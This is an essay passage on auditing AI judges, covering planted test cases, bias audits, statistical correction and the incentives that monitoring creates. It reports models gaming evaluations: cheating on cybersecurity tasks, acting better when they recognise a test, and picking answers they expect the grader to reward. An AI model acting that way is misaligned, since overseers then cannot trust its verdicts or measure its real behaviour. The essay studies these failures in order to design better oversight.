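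In a straight chain, the problem is instead that each monitor needs a larger reward than the one before. Suppose a monitor discovers a false report, and the person responsible faces a fine of 100. That person will pay up to 100 for silence, so the reward for exposing the report must be at least 100. But that reward also tempts the monitor to invent accusations. If the next monitor accuses such liars 80% of the time, the fine for inventing an accusation must be at least 100 / 0.8 = 125. The next monitor's reward must then be at least 125 as well, and ten levels up from the first, the reward exceeds 900. Strulovici proves that if rewards are capped, honest investigation breaks down along the whole chain. The proof assumes that monitors have no conscience, can make deals with their neighbours and sometimes miss wrongdoing.

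A chain of AI judges checking one another needs to end with someone who knows the correct verdict from another source. Sometimes it ends with another model instead. The test set in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* contains 54 examples of code. Human experts scored 15, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. A judge that agrees with those 39 labels may just share the labelling model's mistakes.

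### Violations that the employer arranges

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes that an employer secretly arrange some violations and reward the monitor for reporting them. In Rahman's example, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the money in the till with the bills every night. Bob has no reason to count if she pays him a fixed wage, and if she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one every night without counting.

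So Ann sometimes takes money from the till herself. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Suppose she takes money one night in ten, and counting costs Bob the equivalent of 1. Rahman's formula pays 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 for correctly reporting no mismatch and 1 / 0.1 = 10 for correctly reporting one. If Bob counts, he earns on average

0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 1.

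If he always gives the same report without counting, he also earns 1, so slightly higher payments make counting worthwhile. American airports use a similar test when they superimpose images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens.

The scheme fails if someone tells Bob when Ann has taken money. It would also punish him for reporting a real theft on a night when she had taken nothing. That doesn't happen in Rahman's model, because workers behave when the monitor is watching. But AI judges see genuine faults all the time, so an operator who pays a supplier for accuracy should base the payment only on cases with known answers.

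### How many planted cases are enough?

An operator can test a judge by adding flawed submissions to its ordinary work. If the judge wrongly passes 5% of such submissions, the chance that it catches all n planted ones is 0.95ⁿ. For n = 59, this is 0.0485, so the operator needs 59 planted submissions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Share of planted cases the judge wrongly passes | Cases needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
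|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A perfect result on 59 cases is good evidence that the judge's false acceptance rate is below 5%, but it does not show that the rate is zero.

The planted cases also have to be varied, because testing a judge with 59 arithmetic mistakes wouldn't show whether it catches medical ones. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a few wrong verdicts on one subject changed how a model behaved on that subject. If a judge is unreliable on a subject that makes up 1% of its work, the operator needs 299 randomly chosen cases for a 95% chance of including that subject at least once. The operator can cover every subject with fewer cases by deliberately choosing some from each.

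The results can also help correct a product's overall score. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's error rates into the estimate of quality. In the simplest version of this idea, the true share of good answers is

(share accepted − f) / (t − f),

where t is the share of good answers that the judge accepts and f is the share of bad ones. One of the judges in Wang's study initially had t = 0.80 and f = 0.265. If it accepted half of a product's answers, the true share of good ones would be (0.50 − 0.265) / (0.80 − 0.265) = 0.44. But f rose to 0.86 during training, so the operator has to keep measuring these rates on the product's latest work.

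### Hearing the same case again

An auditor can also test a judge without knowing the correct verdict, by changing one irrelevant detail and submitting the case again. Human judges would remember the first hearing, so Spamann and Klöhn had to give different versions to different judges. An AI judge can start each case with no memory of earlier ones, so an auditor can compare the same judge's verdicts on both versions and repeat the test thousands of times.

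In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues ran twelve tests of this kind on seven language models and eight typed decision models. Each judge received 972 original comparisons twice and 13,251 altered versions once. They called a judge biased on a test only if the 95% interval for the share of prompts it reacted to wrongly, beyond random variation, was entirely above 5%.

Every typed decision model was biased on three to eight of the twelve tests. The 2026 language models were less biased overall, but averaged over all the tests, they still reacted wrongly to about 9 to 11 of every 100 prompts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 9 for GPT-4o from 2024. So although newer judges have lost most of their position bias, they are not generally harder to influence.

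The tests also show why auditors need controls. For a typical typed decision model, adding a note that one assistant belonged to a group such as refugees changed about 3 verdicts in 100. A note that it was a software engineer changed about 4, so the effect came from adding a note, regardless of its content. Gupta and colleagues' experiment on leniency lacked this kind of control.

An audit's result also depends on which answer the auditor changes. Adding a fake citation to the worse answer raised a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, because the model counted the citation against the answer. Adding one to the better answer lowered the model's accuracy to 41%. An auditor who changed only the worse answers would have concluded that fake citations made the model more accurate.

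Retraining can bring a bias back. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts per 100 beyond what chance would explain. Two typed decision models built on it changed 26 and 27 per 100 by the same measure. An operator should therefore repeat the tests after every change to the judge. Repeating them would cost only a few dollars.

These tests work only if the altered detail is irrelevant to quality, so someone has to know what good work looks like before deciding which preferences are biases. Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone, for example, may also make it less clear, which could justify a different verdict. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that the same problem affects attempts to correct a judge for favouring long answers. The correction helped on a test where length was unrelated to quality, but made the results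 slightly worse on one where longer answers tended to rank higher. GPT-4 produced the reference ranking for the second test and may itself have favoured detail.

### What does a bias guarantee cover?

In March 2026, Feuer and colleagues proposed bias-bounded evaluation, which turns such measurements into a mathematical guarantee. The method first measures Δ, the typical change in a batch of scores when one answer changes in a way that should not matter, such as its formatting. It can then shrink all the scores towards a common centre, which reduces Δ, and it adds random noise. The guarantee is

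P(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ,

where M(D) is the final set of scores for the original batch, M(D′) is the set for the altered batch, and the vertical bars measure the distance between them. In words, the probability that the scores differ by more than a chosen tolerance τ is at most δ.

The version the researchers used requires Δ√(2/δ) < τ, so with τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, Δ must be below about 0.035. If Δ is 0.35, the method has to shrink the scores to about a tenth of their original spread.

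That would also shrink a real difference of 1 point between two products to 0.1, so the bias would stay just as large relative to the difference. The noise doesn't remove the bias either, because the guarantee sets an upper limit on it and would still hold if the noise were close to zero. The method is therefore better at preventing a small bias from looking like a large difference in quality than at producing a fairer ranking.

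Feuer and colleagues tested the score adjustment with four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions. The adjusted scores correlated with the original rankings at 0.61 to 0.99. These correlations show that the adjustment preserved much of the original ranking, but not whether that ranking was correct.

The guarantee covers only that batch of work, and only the kinds of changes the auditor measured or unknown kinds whose effects are no larger. It also describes the average change, while a developer who tries thousands of versions of an answer is looking for the most favourable one. And it concerns the verdict this judge would have reached without the bias, which may still be wrong.

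### When the judge recognises a test

A planted case is a poor test if the judge recognises it and takes more care than usual. The current evidence comes from AI agents rather than judges. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told two Claude models that their task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs without this notice and 7% with it, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

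According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of Anthropic's own audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this changed the model's behaviour. An AI judge produced these scores, so someone needs to check that judge too.

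More realistic tests may help. Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026) describes Siren, which puts agents in realistic simulations designed to tempt them. An auditor of judges can more simply choose ordinary cases at random after the judge has decided them. This works like the back-checks in Gujarat, and the judge cannot tell which cases the auditor will choose.

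Back-checks of random submissions need more cases than tests with planted flaws, because much of the ordinary work is good. If 20% of submissions are flawed and the judge passes 5% of those, only 1% of all submissions are false acceptances. For a 95% chance of finding a false acceptance, the auditor would need 299 random submissions but only 59 planted cases. Auditors can also compare the results of the two methods. A judge that passes 1% of planted flaws but 5% of similar flaws in ordinary work may be recognising the planted ones as tests.

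### How much checking can a weak judge save?

Checking verdicts against ground truth is expensive, so an operator may want to check a few and correct the rest statistically. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a product's 10,000 answers, and experts examine 200 others. The judge accepts 82% of those 200, but only 70% are correct. The corrected estimate of the product's accuracy is

0.80 + (0.70 − 0.82) = 0.68.

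This removes the judge's bias on average, but the experts' small sample still leaves some uncertainty. How much expert work the judge saves depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones. With unlimited verdicts from the judge and the best statistical method, the number of expert verdicts needed falls from n to

n × (1 − ρ²).

A correlation of 0.9 saves 81% of the experts' work, while a correlation of 0.5 saves only 25%.

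Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the evaluated system, no such correction can reduce the ground truth needed by more than half. Suppose a new model answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. The judge would answer 850 correctly, and it marks the model wrong whenever their answers differ. If their errors are unrelated, the judge catches 85 of the model's 100 mistakes but rejects 135 of its correct answers. The judge's ρ² is then about 0.26, so the operator still needs 74 expert verdicts for every 100 needed without the judge.

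In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, savings of more than half were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A weak judge can still be useful if checking an answer is easier than finding one, because the limit depends on how accurate its verdicts are.

Without correction, a weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose models A and B give the same answers as the judge, except that A correctly answers 5 of the questions the judge gets wrong and B correctly answers 10. B is better but gets a lower score because it disagrees with the judge more often. Even a judge that is right 85% of the time could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so only a gap of more than 30 points guarantees that it ranks the two models correctly.

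### Where correct verdicts come from

Experts can judge open-ended work, but they are expensive and hard to bring back. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions for European executives, relied on human experts and found that frontier models fell short of their judgment. It notes that a new group of experts would give different scores, and that adding newer models becomes harder once the original group is unavailable. The operator could test new judges against the experts' saved verdicts on old answers, but those answers would not include the new models' mistakes.

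For software, an operator can run the program against a set of tests, but these tests can also be corrupted. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined attempts by 22 models to solve cybersecurity tasks. Under an ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. An audit that treated every pass as a correct solution would have accepted the solutions obtained by cheating.

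Machine-checked proofs are harder to corrupt because a program verifies every step. People still need to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, since a correct proof of the wrong theorem will also pass.

Some work can be judged by its later results, such as whether a forecast came true. Tirole's argument for linking a supervisor's pay to later results also applies to companies that supply AI judges. But later results may come too late to help with training, and they may exist only for accepted work, because nobody uses a product that the judge rejected. In that case, they are more useful for finding false acceptances than unfair rejections.

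Other questions have no correct verdict independent of people's reactions. One example, from Lukassen and colleagues, is whether an explanation helps a non-specialist reader. The operator can ask such readers, but they may disagree. If nobody can provide a reliable standard, the operator can report how consistent the judge is, but not how accurate it is.

An auditor can still create some cases with a known answer by damaging good work. In one test, Lukassen and colleagues broke the reasoning in the better of two answers, and a typical typed decision model lowered the probability it gave that answer by 0.83. But finding a deliberate mistake is easier than ranking two competent essays, so passing such a test is weak evidence that a model can rank essays well.

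### Does replacing a judge deter the next one?

A human judge may refuse a bribe for fear of losing the job. Replacing an AI judge after a bad audit can raise the average quality of judges even if none of them expects or fears replacement. Retraining can also improve a judge by rewarding accurate verdicts on cases where the correct verdict is known. Replacement and retraining act as deterrents only if the judge changes its verdicts because it anticipates them.

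Some models cheat less on evaluations when they are warned against it. Kouremetis compared an ordinary prompt with one that told the models to work honestly and a third that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% under the ordinary prompt to 8.5% under the strictest, but four models cheated more after a warning. The strictest prompt contained both clearer rules and a threat, so the experiment doesn't show which of them reduced cheating.

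Some models also appear to think about how training will change them. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 worrying that dishonest shortcuts would contaminate training data. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 sometimes chose an answer that it believed was wrong but expected the answer key to reward. These are individual examples, and again the models were not acting as judges. But a judge that reasoned like Fable 5.2 might give the verdict it expected its auditor to want.

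A direct test of deterrence would warn some judges that they could be replaced, give others a neutral message of the same length, and compare the two groups. The warning should cover wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances, because a judge warned only about wrong acceptances could avoid them by rejecting everything.

Choosing the judge with the best test score can also reward luck. Suppose an operator tests 20 judges on 59 planted cases, and each judge wrongly passes 5% of flawed work. Each has a 4.85% chance of a perfect score, so if their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − (1 − 0.0485)²⁰, or about 63%. The operator could then choose that judge over 19 others that are just as good. Testing on a second set of cases would reveal errors in most judges that got a perfect score by luck.

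Repeated selection can also favour judges that recognise planted cases. If the operator keeps replacing judges that fail these cases, those that remain may be more accurate in general or only better at spotting a test. A supplier paid only for results on planted cases has a reason to encourage better test-spotting. The operator should therefore base part of the payment on back-checks of ordinary verdicts, using correct answers from someone who gains nothing from a favourable result.
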